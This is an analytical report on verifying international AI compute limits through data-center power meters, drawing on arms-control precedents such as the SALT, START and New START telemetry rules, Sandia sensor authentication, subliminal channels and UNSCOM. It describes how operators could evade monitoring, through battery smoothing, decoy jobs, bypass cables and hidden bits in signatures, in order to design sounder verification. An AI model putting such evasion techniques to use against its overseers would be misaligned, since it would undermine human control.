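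Coe and Vaynman test this against three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in plain view of spies. Limits on air and land forces would have needed inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". A lab with less compute than its rivals believe could have a similar motive for masking its power use.

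The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but later concluded SALT I, once satellites could check compliance without inspections. In negotiating the treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. The final version gave inspectors narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

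The third case, Iraq, most resembles a lab that masks its power use for security. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for his personal security. It feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

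*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes the trade-off as present in every agreement with monitoring, though its severity varies. According to Coe and Vaynman, much depends on which other secrets are kept in the same place. By that standard, a meter on a building's feed is a mild intrusion, since it reveals the amount and timing of work, while a probe on a chip's cable is more serious. AI chips also have a drawback that warships did not, because the same hardware serves ordinary customers and, as Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), states do not want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses.

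### Objections to this account

Some critics doubt that monitoring is the main obstacle. The American security think tank NIPP (2026) argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep agreements alive. Coe and Vaynman would reply to the first point that even a hostile state gains from avoiding the cost of an arms race, if the other side would catch it cheating. The second point is harder to answer because their model assumes that detection leads to punishment, and better meters will not deter cheating if a government ignores the violations it detects.

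An older study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that the most serious problems of verification were political, with technology well ahead of political will. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition is strong because the monitoring that would satisfy one side's hawks is dangerous to the other side. In a book published this year, Vaynman adds that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible, and also affects how intrusive their verification is. On that view, the same power meter might be acceptable one year and unacceptable another, even if it reveals the same information.

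States may also want more from arms control than savings. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage, and shows how the Nixon administration combined them in the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge such motives but argue that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply. This reply is less convincing if the superiority would be permanent. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, applies their theory to AI and notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. A race that could give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. In the model, such a monopoly means a very large G, which pushes the minimum detection rate towards certainty. Another War on the Rocks article gives more reason for hope, finding that states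 have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

Two of the model's assumptions fit power metering badly. The first is that monitors never accuse an innocent state, whereas the cadence detector sometimes flags permitted work. Frequent false alarms would make punishment less credible and compliance less attractive. The second is that everyone knows at once when a state has succeeded in arming. But a state could train a forbidden AI model and keep it secret, so the verifier could not count on discovering the breach afterwards and would need a better chance of catching it during the run.

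### The conflict that is left

Masking defeats verification when the verifier has no right to put a meter between the chips and the equipment that masks their power use, or when the masking is part of the computation itself. At a declared site where batteries serve a row of racks or the whole building, a verifier with access can still measure the rhythm of the chips' power use, even when the site's draw from the grid is flat.

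The lab still gives up some secrecy by allowing that meter. With a battery, it loses fairly little, because the level and dates of its power use were already visible from the grid and the cadence gives only weak hints about its methods. If the lab runs its own generators to hide the level and dates, a meter on the chips' side reveals both. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the inspectors could be working for the same government as the spies the lab wanted to keep out. At such a site, how much secrecy the lab loses depends on how much of the meter's reading the inspectors can take home.

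## How missile treaties dealt with hidden test signals

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile tests. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. The testing state wants to keep telemetry secret because it describes a weapon, but the other side wants to record it to help check whether the weapon breaks a treaty. Between 1979 and 2010, Washington and Moscow tried three different rules for telemetry, in SALT II, START I and New START.

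### What telemetry showed

According to the US Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, telemetry reveals a missile's launch weight, how long its engines burn, and how often it manoeuvres to release a reentry vehicle, the part built to carry a warhead. It also reveals the missile's throw-weight, which is the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the device that releases them, and any decoys.

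SALT II, which Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, limited several of these quantities. Each side could develop only one new type of light intercontinental missile. The treaty's text, published online by the Federation of American Scientists, defines a missile as new if, among other things, its throw-weight differs by more than 5% from that of an existing type.

A small calculation shows how encryption could hide such a difference. Above the atmosphere, an accelerometer on the missile reads

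a = F / m,

where F is the engine's thrust and m the missile's remaining mass. Suppose the last stage has a thrust of 200,000 newtons and the accelerometer reads 50 m/s² just before the engine stops. The remaining mass is then 4,000 kg. If the empty stage weighs 1,000 kg, the throw-weight is 3,000 kg. Now suppose that the testing state encrypts the engine data, and the observer can estimate the thrust only to within 10%. The throw-weight could be anything from 2,600 to 3,400 kg, an error of 13% either way. The observer could no longer tell whether the missile was a new type, even with a perfect accelerometer reading.

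Encrypting telemetry was also an ordinary military security measure. The Congressional Research Service notes that intelligence services want data on weapon characteristics that no treaty limits, and that both countries would have monitored each other's forces even without an agreement. A state that encrypted its telemetry was therefore hiding data from the same ships, aircraft and ground stations that checked its compliance. Similarly, a lab that masks its power signature to protect its secrets may also hide it from those verifying compute limits.

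### SALT II: no concealment that impedes verification

In their 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means and not to conceal forces in ways that impeded verification. SALT II repeated both promises.

The American government's legal analysis of START I, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes interference as destroying, blinding or jamming the other side's sensors. Concealment instead hides the object from the sensors without affecting them. At a data center, tampering with a verifier's meter would be interference, while using a battery to flatten the load could at most be concealment.

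SALT II banned only deliberate concealment, not encryption as such. Each side could encrypt telemetry except when doing so "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The treaty did not list the measurements needed for verification, so, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the country conducting the test decided what it could encrypt.

Whether encryption impeded verification depended on what else the other side could measure. If American radar could track a Soviet missile's acceleration accurately, the loss of some telemetry mattered less. But the Soviets did not know how good American radar was, and the Americans did not know what the encrypted channels contained, so neither side had enough information to judge whether encryption impeded verification.

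Such disputes belonged in the Standing Consultative Commission, a body of American and Soviet representatives that the two governments set up in December 1972. Under SALT II, the parties were to use it to consider ambiguous situations and cases in which one side had unintentionally impeded verification, and to provide information there "on a voluntary basis". The treaty gave the commission no power to rule against either government and provided for no outside judge.

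This arrangement worked better for clearing up misunderstandings than for settling disputes that involved secrets. To complain precisely about encryption, the United States would have had to identify the measurements it was missing, which would have revealed the ones it could already intercept or estimate. A vague complaint was safer, but the Soviet Union could reply that verification didn't require the encrypted data.

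The commission did not end the dispute. In 1986 President Reagan abandoned SALT II and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, cited Soviet encryption as one of the violations. He also accused the Soviet Union of deploying a second new type of missile, the SS-25. The two charges are connected because throw-weight helped to define a new type of missile, and telemetry was a way to measure throw-weight. The treaty was never ratified, so neither side was ever fully bound by it, but the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* says both formally observed its main limits until 1986.

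### START I: broadcast everything, with listed exceptions

START I, signed in 1991, replaced the argument over what "impedes" verification with a general duty to disclose. According to the treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, the testing state had to take measurements during every flight test and broadcast all of them. The treaty banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams that only the sender's own receivers could pick up, and encapsulation, which means recording the data on board and recovering it later. The testing state could still choose what to measure. In the separate article on concealment, the negotiators dropped the word "deliberate".

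After each flight, the testing state also handed over tapes of the broadcast and the information needed to read them. According to the government's legal analysis of these rules, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* (Federation of American Scientists), the other side received the format of every channel, but the testing state had to name only the measurements needed to work out the missile's acceleration, the separation of its stages, and the release of its reentry vehicles. It could identify channels irrelevant to those questions by code instead of by name.

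The exceptions allowed each side to encrypt or encapsulate data on at most eleven flight tests a year, and a test that used both methods counted twice. Each side could use encryption only on tests of retired or former missile types and on two tests a year of one existing type. It could encrypt only data from the missile's front section after that section had separated from the rest. The Congressional Research Service explains that the parties kept the exceptions narrow so that neither could easily use them to hide tests of new or improved missiles.

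START I also made complaints easier to handle. A state that received an incomplete or unreadable tape had 45 days to report the problem, and the sender then had 30 days to explain it or supply a new copy. If that failed, either side could go to the treaty's joint commission. A state could complain about a missing stretch of tape without proving a motive or revealing what its radar could see.

### New START: agreed data from a few tests

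When the United States and Russia negotiated New START, Russia opposed a requirement to broadcast all its telemetry. It argued that this would be unequal because it was testing new missiles, while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. As a compromise, the two countries agreed to exchange telemetry from an equal number of launches each, up to five a year.

Under the telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, a state that might offer a launch for exchange had to announce the radio frequencies in advance and leave the relevant data unencrypted. On any other launch, it could deny access to the data by any method. The exchange excluded all data originating in the reentry vehicles. Each year, the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission set the number of launches whose data would be exchanged. Its February 2012 *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and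 SLBMs* (2012), for example, covered launches from the previous year.

An article in The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, objected that the parties had agreed to exchange data on only one launch a year and that Russia would probably choose a test of an ageing missile. That is a serious weakness if the purpose is to learn about new Russian weapons. But Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need telemetry to verify New START. The treaty did not limit throw-weight or count each missile's warheads by the number released in tests. The parties kept the exchange for transparency.

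The exchange depended on relations between the two governments. In June 2023, after Russia had suspended its participation, the United States also stopped providing telemetry, according to the trade publication Inside Defense. The treaty, which the parties had extended by five years in 2021, expired in February 2026.

### Applying the three rules to a smoothed data center

The treaties offer three kinds of rule for an operator whose battery turns a 30 MW swing into a flat grid load:

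| Rule | Treaty | What it would mean for the operator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment that impedes verification | SALT II | May smooth unless the verifier can then no longer check the limit | The two sides may disagree about what impedes |
| No hiding of the signal, apart from listed exceptions | START I | May smooth the grid load but must give the verifier the unsmoothed signal | Exposes nearly all the site's activity |
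| Exchange of agreed data | New START | Hands over records from some days and may hide the rest | The operator may pick harmless days |

Under SALT II's rule, the same battery could be legal or illegal depending on what the agreement limits. If the agreement capped a site's monthly electricity use, the battery would conceal nothing the verifier needed, because it hardly changes the total. If the agreement banned large training runs and the verifier relied on the rhythm of training iterations in the power draw, the battery would impede verification unless the verifier also had a meter between the battery and the chips.

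The parties could reduce the argument by replacing "impedes" with a number. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, equipment that removed half of the cadence barely affected detection, so an agreement could allow operators to remove at most half of the swing before it reaches the verifier's meter. In the example, that would leave 15 MW swinging once a second, which a utility might not accept. There may be no limit at a single meter that suits both the grid and the verifier, in which case the parties would need a second meter on the chips' side of the equipment.

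A data-center rule modeled on START I would not need to ban batteries. START I let missile designers build what they liked, provided the other side could receive the measurements. Likewise, an operator could smooth its grid load for any reason if it gave the verifier readings from the chips' side of the batteries. The rule would have to list the ways of defeating those readings, such as running decoy jobs, which, like jamming, hide the real signal among false ones.

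START I allowed exceptions for eleven tests, but a compute agreement would need to measure exceptions in a different unit. A site with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak performs about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so it would reach a limit of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Eleven days of permitted masking would cover 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of that limit. An agreement could keep the hidden total well below the limit, however large the sites became, by setting its masking quota in operations and adding them up across all the linked sites.

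New START's rule would protect the lab best, since the lab would disclose only samples of its activity. But the operator must not choose the days, or it could train in other weeks and hand over records of serving. Instead, the operator could record every day and the verifier could pick five days at random after the year ends. If a day's record reliably shows training, those five days would reveal a 90-day run 76% of the time, but a 30-day run only 35% of the time. Twenty random days would reveal the 30-day run 83% of the time.

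Russia's objection to broadcasting everything would probably come up again. If one country trained far more models than the other, its labs would give up more secrets even if both countries shared the same number of days of data. Gates's argument is also relevant, because an agreement that limited only the number of chips at a site, not what they did, might not need the cadence.

### Where the comparison fails

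A missile flight lasts about half an hour, and New START covered at most five flights a year on each side. A data center runs for 8,760 hours a year, over which a meter taking ten readings a second would record 315 million. Missile tests also start at a known time, which START I required the testing state to announce. A training run can start at any time without a visible event, particularly if the site is already busy.

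Continuous operation helps the verifier, though, because a 90-day training run gives a detector 25,920 five-minute windows to collect evidence, while a missile test offers only one chance to record the signal.

The governments that signed the missile treaties owned the missiles, but companies own most large AI data centers and would be bound only if the host state passed laws to enforce the agreement. A company would also worry about who received its data. START I barred the receiving government from publishing telemetry without the other side's consent, according to the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*. Copying that rule would keep the power readings from the public, but a lab may still fear that the receiving government would pass them to the lab's foreign competitors.

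Encryption's only purpose is to deny information to outsiders, so the dispute over SALT II was about whether the denial mattered for verification. A data center's battery, however, may be there only to protect the grid, so a ban on "deliberate" concealment would be very hard to enforce.

SALT II also exempted existing construction practices from its concealment rule. A similar exemption in a compute agreement would help operators that had already installed smoothing equipment. But by the time the agreement was signed, the exemption could cover many of the largest sites and leave the rule with little effect.

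A state testing missiles could not simply stop producing telemetry, because its engineers needed it to find out why a missile failed. By contrast, a lab doesn't need its iteration cadence to reach the grid, because it can still monitor its chips after a battery removes the signal. A verifier can therefore expect operators to remove the cadence whenever that is cheap, even if they have nothing to hide.

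START I had another safeguard that smoothing removes. The treaty allowed limited onboard recording while a reentry vehicle passed through the stage of its descent when radio signals cannot escape. The testing state still had to broadcast, where it could, what it measured before and after that stage, so the other side could check the tape against its own recording. A verifier who receives power records from a smoothed site has no independent record of the cadence. The verifier could check total energy against the grid meter. But an operator could delete the 30 MW swing from its records without changing the 89.5 MW average, so the verifier would have to rely on the meter that made the record.

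## How both sides could trust the same meter

A trusted meter is one that both the verifier and the operator accept as giving genuine readings and not spying on the operator. A verifier who depends on a single meter inside the operator's building fears that the operator will run a cable around the meter, swap it for a copy, or send false readings. The operator fears that the meter on its cable contains a hidden microphone or radio transmitter, or a switch that could cut the power.

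Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, distinguishes authenticating equipment from authenticating data. Authenticating the equipment means establishing that it accurately reports conditions at the site. Authenticating the data means establishing that the readings came from that equipment, in the right period, and that nobody altered them afterwards. Cryptography can do most of the data authentication, but authenticating the equipment still depends on seals, inspections and people.

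### Sensors for a nuclear test ban

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on both tasks for a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Each side would put seismometers on the other's territory to detect underground explosions. According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, the design placed the seismometers in a steel tube inside a drill hole filled with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig them out would shake them, so they would probably record the tampering.

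A power meter's reading falls if an operator diverts part of the load around the meter. It also falls when the operator switches off some servers, so a lower reading alone doesn't prove tampering.

The host, the state with the sensor on its territory, had to be able to read every message, or the sensor could send out anything it picked up. The monitor, the state receiving the data, had to know that the host had not forged the messages. Ordinary encryption would have prevented forgery, but it would also have kept the host from reading them.

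Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, developed a solution called authentication without secrecy. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains it with a 48-bit message. The sensor adds 16 zeros to the message and encrypts all 64 bits together. When the monitor decrypts the result, it accepts the message only if it ends in 16 zeros. There are 2^64 possible encrypted texts, and only 2^48 of them decrypt to something with that ending. A host that makes up an encrypted text therefore succeeds with a probability of

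2^48 / 2^64 = 1 / 65,536.

This works only if the host cannot encrypt messages. In older systems, the same key encrypted and decrypted, so the host could receive the key only after each message had left, and had to trust the monitor until then. Two-key systems removed that delay because the decrypting key cannot encrypt. The host holds the decrypting key from the start and reads each message before forwarding it, while the encrypting key stays inside the sealed sensor.

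A state could also have disowned a genuine message by claiming that an official had defected with the key. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the parties dealt with this by having the sensor generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held them.

A verifier that could forge readings might also cheat, by inventing a training run and accusing the operator of a breach. A later Sandia paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposes linking two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can then forge a message undetectably unless all the parties conspire, and an outside arbiter can check who is right. The paper presents this as a complete solution after nearly two decades of work, but it assumes that the sensor is sound and covers only attacks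 on the data.

### Hidden bits in the signature

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a flaw Simmons found in a plan the United States was considering in 1978. The plan would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Trucks would move 100 missiles at random among the silos, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would send a single signed bit, full or empty. Ten more bits would be enough to identify a silo, since 2^10 is 1,024, and would let the Soviet Union find the missiles and destroy them in a first strike.

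The signature could carry hidden bits. In the simplest version, the sensor secretly holds two encryption keys whose outputs decrypt to the same message. It uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the text, finds exactly the message it expected, and sees no sign that anything else was sent.

Digital signatures made the problem worse, because many schemes allow a large number of valid signatures for each message and the device picks one at random. Simmons showed how to replace the random number with a secret. One of his examples uses ElGamal's signature scheme, which works as follows with very small numbers. Everyone knows p = 23 and w = 5. The device has a secret key u = 7 and publishes k = 5^7 mod 23 = 17, where "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23. To sign a reading m, it picks a number r and computes

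x = w^r mod p,

then finds the y for which

m = u·x + r·y (mod p − 1).

The signature is the pair x and y. Suppose the device smuggles out the number 3 while signing a reading of 19. It sets r = 3, which gives x = 5^3 mod 23 = 10 and y = 5, because 7 × 10 + 3 × 5 = 85, which leaves 19 after division by 22. The host checks that w^m and k^x × x^y leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 7, so the signature is valid. An inspector who knows u solves 19 = 70 + 5r (mod 22) and gets r = 3. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the host could not recover r or tell whether the device had picked it at random.

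An inspector needs the secret key u to read this message, so generating the key inside the sealed box gives some protection. Another method lets the inspector read a message without the key. The device tries random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the message, which takes about 1,000 tries on average and is little work for a modern chip.

According to Simmons, by 1998 a single signature in the most popular schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits. A power meter that signed each of ten readings a second could then leak 2,000 bits a second, or more than 20 megabytes a day. Signing one record a day would limit the leak to 200 bits a day, but a 256-bit encryption key could still leak in two days if something in the box could capture it.

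The textbook chapter recommends a signature scheme that makes no random choices, such as RSA. Each message then has only one valid signature, so a host that checks the signature can be sure it contains no hidden bits. Sandia's seismic design used RSA for about 100 million bits of data a day. A meter that takes ten 16-bit readings a second produces about 14 million bits a day.

If a scheme does need random numbers, the host can interfere with them. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposes making the host an "active warden". The monitor checks each message by sending the sensor random questions, and the host mixes its own random numbers into the questions and answers as they pass. The monitor can still confirm that the message is genuine, but the mixing destroys any hidden content. The sensor can still leak one bit by breaking off the exchange, but the host would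 notice. Desmedt also points out that a device can hide information in the strength or timing of its signal, which no change to the signature can prevent. To hide the timing, an operator could store the meter's messages and forward them at a fixed hour.

### A meter that reports only to inspectors

A lab that fears foreign intelligence may want the meter to encrypt its readings so that only the inspectors can read them. But then the operator could not check what the meter was sending out of the building. The host of a seismic station could not accept this arrangement.

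Signing the readings before encrypting them solves most of the problem. The meter signs its readings in plain text, and the operator reads them and checks the signature. The operator then encrypts the message with a key it shares with the verifier. A spy who taps the line can't read the message, and the operator knows what it has sent. The verifier loses little by letting the operator see the readings, because the operator can measure its own power use anyway.

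A rigged meter could hide a message even in plain-text readings by replacing the last digit of each, which is mostly noise, so the parties would also have to limit how detailed the output may be.

The most detailed recent design for checking what leaves a data center deals with network traffic instead of power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device for the link between a data center and the outside world. The device computes hashes, or short fingerprints, of all the data that pass and sends only those to the verifier. A passive optical splitter on the line to the verifier gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else was sent. Optical isolators keep the operator from interfering with the verifier's branch. Where network protocols need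 random values, the two sides generate them jointly so that neither can choose them. Another component re-times the hashes.

As a result, the two sides never have to trust the same processor. Cankaya and colleagues consider this important because it is hard to establish that a chip can be trusted. They cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique sufficient to vet a chip against a highly capable adversary, who might alter the chemical doping of its transistors or substitute a different die inside the package.

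The same idea would suit a power meter. One sensor and one simple digitiser could send the same numbers to two computers, one belonging to each side. The verifier's computer would write the report, and the operator's would predict what the report should contain. The two sides would need to jointly vet only the sensor and the digitiser.

### From the sensor to the seal

The sensor could be a clamp that closes around the cable and measures the current's magnetic field, or an in-line sensor that the current flows through. An in-line sensor is harder to fool, but a fault or a hidden switch in it could cut power to a hall of servers. A clamp can't do that, and inspectors can fit it without interrupting the supply, so an operator who fears sabotage would probably prefer a clamp. Either kind also needs a voltage reading to calculate power.

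A clamp measures the net current through its loop. An operator could lower the reading by passing a second cable through the loop with current flowing the other way. The meter's sealed housing would therefore have to enclose the clamp and a length of the cable on both sides of it.

The type of clamp also matters. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, which doesn't register a steady current, and their model ignores changes slower than 34 cycles a second. These limits don't matter on an ordinary building feed, where the current alternates 50 or 60 times a second and the training cadence appears as a slow rise and fall in the size of those alternations. On a direct-current cable, such as one between a battery and its converter, the same coil would miss both the total current and the once-a-second swing.

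The housing should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a mark an inspector can find. Tamper-proofing, which prevents interference, is much harder for a box that stands in the operator's building for years. One expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had defeated every dedicated security chip they had obtained. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges for monitoring AI hardware.

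As well as using seals, inspectors could connect a load of known size downstream of the meter at a random moment and check that the reading rises by the right amount. This test would expose a meter that reads too low, or one whose output the operator has replaced with an old recording. It would not expose a separate cable to other servers, and inspectors could find such a cable only by examining the wiring.

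The signature then protects the readings on their way out. Each signed record would include the time and a running number, so the verifier would notice a repeat or a gap. Signing sensor data is well established. Another Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends two-key authentication at all critical stations of a test-ban network, where many states have to trust the same data. Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* describes working hardware that authenticates sensor data, both in a new system and as an addition to an old one. Even so, Gargiulo and Kulp think that an outside probe would probably need continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator.

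### Joint inspection and random selection

If one side builds the meters, the other will suspect hidden functions. For the seismic sensors, engineers proposed that one party make several units and the other dismantle a sample. The parties would install the rest, and the maker could not know in advance which units those would be. Generating the keys after sealing also helps, because a dismantled unit contains no secret that the operator could copy into a counterfeit.

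This works well for a single meter on a building's feed. Suppose the verifier delivers ten units, and the operator installs one at random and takes the other nine apart. If the verifier has bugged one unit, the operator has a nine in ten chance of finding it. If the verifier has bugged two or more, the operator is certain to find at least one. This assumes the bug is visible to someone who takes the unit apart.

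Sampling works less well with a meter on every rack, which would take about 500 meters for 100 MW of recent equipment. If the verifier bugged five of the 500 and the operator dismantled 50 at random, the operator would find a bug only 41% of the time. Sampling helps the verifier more, because a spy may need only one well-placed bug, while hiding a large training run requires tampering with many meters. To hide 10 MW of servers, the operator would have to tamper with about 50 of the 500 meters, and inspectors who opened 20 at random would find at least one of those 88% of the time.

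Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same device, with a design that is as simple as possible, open to inspection and perhaps jointly developed. The operator would scan every unit, take a random sample apart, and watch the manufacture and assembly. The verifier would rely on suppliers it trusts and regularly inspect a random sample of the sealed housings. The devices would have no internet connection, which would also stop the verifier from sending a command to many of them at once. Using one design everywhere discourages deliberate flaws, because a state that built a weakness into the meters would have the same weakness at its own sites.

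A power meter can be simple. Taking ten readings a second requires so little computing that its designers could use an old, slow chip, whose larger features are easier to examine under a microscope than a modern processor's.

Inspections also depend on the inspectors' attention. A Los Alamos paper, *Research Agenda for Nontrad Auth in AC* (2010), suggests that a host might use distraction or sleight of hand to undermine the authentication of equipment, and notes that nobody had yet examined such human factors. For instance, a state could swap a vetted meter for another while the inspectors looked away. Baker and colleagues point out that hosts in nuclear arms control have for decades escorted inspectors throughout their visits, which reassures the host but also gives it chances to deceive them.

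### Backup meters and the electricity bill

A meter that fails leaves a gap in the record, and the verifier may not be able to tell an accident from sabotage. At the site with 100,000 H100s described earlier, a one-day gap could hide about 3.5% of a 10^26 limit. A meter that is out of service 1% of the time misses about 88 hours a year, while two such meters that fail independently would both be out for less than an hour a year. Sabotage could disable both at once, though, so the backup should be in a separate housing and preferably use a different kind of sensor. If the operator adds its own meter to the same cable, any disagreement between the readings would give both sides something specific to investigate.

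The utility's bill is a check from outside the building. A bypass cable avoids the verifier's meter, but its electricity still passes through the utility's meter unless the operator generates it on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a related method called power accounting, in which inspectors calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare this with the site's actual draw. If the site draws more than expected, it may contain undeclared chips.

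The comparison is rough unless the verifier also meters the losses. In the earlier example, the chips used 193 GWh in 90 days. If cooling and electrical losses take 9% to 17% of the site's energy, an accurate bill could be from 212 to 233 GWh. The difference of about 20 GWh could power up to 5.6 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit format on A100s rated at 400 watts, more than half of a 10^26 limit. Separate meters on the cooling plant and the transformers would narrow the range, and they would be far from the lab's most sensitive equipment. The verifier would also have to consider who owns the utility, because a state could order a utility it owns to change its records to hide a run.

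### What exists so far

The individual parts are at very different stages:

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Current sensor | On sale; laboratory test on a single GPU |
| Signed sensor readings | Demonstrated in hardware for test-ban monitoring |
| Signature without hidden bits | Exists |
| Tamper-evident housing | Monitoring precedents exist; protection against a determined state is unsolved |
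| Device without a jointly trusted processor | Specification for network traffic, none for power |
| Random dismantling | Proposed for seismic sensors and for AI monitoring devices |
| Open, jointly vetted meter design | Proposed |
| Backup meters | Ordinary equipment, without an agreed procedure |
| Comparison with the utility's bill | Proposed as power accounting |

Nobody appears to have combined these parts into a trusted meter for a data center. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the sensors as an open problem, because somebody would have to design suitable ones or find them among existing products. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A power meter handles far less data, so a first prototype might cost no more. Showing that it withstands attacks by a state's engineers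 would take longer. Baker and colleagues propose pilot programs with volunteer companies and contests in which outside teams try to defeat the equipment.

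## What a trusted meter may reveal

Even a trustworthy meter on the chips' side of the batteries can harm the lab it monitors, because its readings contain most of what a spy would want to steal, and inspectors may pass them to their governments. The operator therefore needs to know where the readings go as well as how the meter works.

### Inspectors and their governments

Operators have reason to worry that inspections could be used for spying, as reportedly happened in Iraq. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) sent inspectors there after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy banned weapons. In 1999, American newspapers reported that two eavesdropping operations had used its inspections.

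*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that the United States intermittently monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that UNSCOM inspectors had secretly installed. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the monitoring. Its aim was to learn how Iraq hid its weapons, but the people monitored also belonged to Saddam's inner circle. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, summarised reports that the information helped Washington target the regime in its air strikes of December 1998.

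The American government confirmed the eavesdropping, but UN officials disputed what it implied. Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US* cited confidants of Kofi Annan who said the Secretary-General had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the regime. Annan's spokesman rejected that description of Annan's views the same day, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999). UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that his team had facilitated spying, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

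The second operation is less certain. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites remotely (Gellman, March 1999). At first, tapes at each site recorded video and electricity use, and inspectors drove out to collect them. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, relay stations sent the images to Baghdad by radio. Gellman's anonymous sources said that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas in the relays to intercept ordinary military communications without telling UNSCOM's leaders. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny the account. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman when the relays went up, doubted it because Iraqi technicians kept taking the stations apart and should have noticed anything odd.

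Secrets could also leak more simply, without hidden equipment, if a government debriefed inspectors who had studied a lab's power trace. Ekeus recalled that in 1991 American team leaders had reported their findings directly to Washington until he stopped them. A senior American official said in 1999 that Americans on the teams worked only for UNSCOM, but that Washington debriefed them afterwards. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. Even so, Hans Blix, who led the next inspection mission, told Reuters that he could not rule out spies on his team, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy, an American advocacy group.

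### Turning a measurement into a yes or no

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency's inspectors confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons. The radiation that escapes from such a container can prove this, but it can also reveal details of the weapon's design. To keep those details from the inspectors altogether, the partners turned to an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result. The detectors and a computer sit inside a shielded enclosure, and the inspectors see only lights on the outside.

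The computer first uses gamma rays to find the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. A ratio below 0.1 indicates weapons-grade material. It then counts neutrons, most of which come from plutonium-240, to estimate the mass of plutonium-240. Suppose the ratio is 0.06 and the container holds 150 grams of plutonium-240. It must then hold 150 / 0.06 = 2,500 grams of plutonium-239, or 2.65 kg of plutonium in all. If the agreed minimum is 2 kg, the light turns green and the computer erases the measurements. A container with 4 kg would produce the same green light.

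The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, examined whether a state with nuclear weapons and one without could develop such equipment together. In a 2009 exercise the countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the weapon state and British staff playing the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for the warhead's plutonium.

Neither project led to a treaty under which inspectors used the equipment on real warheads, and the Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002. Part of the difficulty is trust in the barrier. Once a device has measured a real weapon, the host may refuse to let inspectors take it away and examine it, because it might have retained secrets. A red light is also hard to interpret, because either a fake warhead or a faulty detector could cause it, and the computer has erased the data that could tell them apart.

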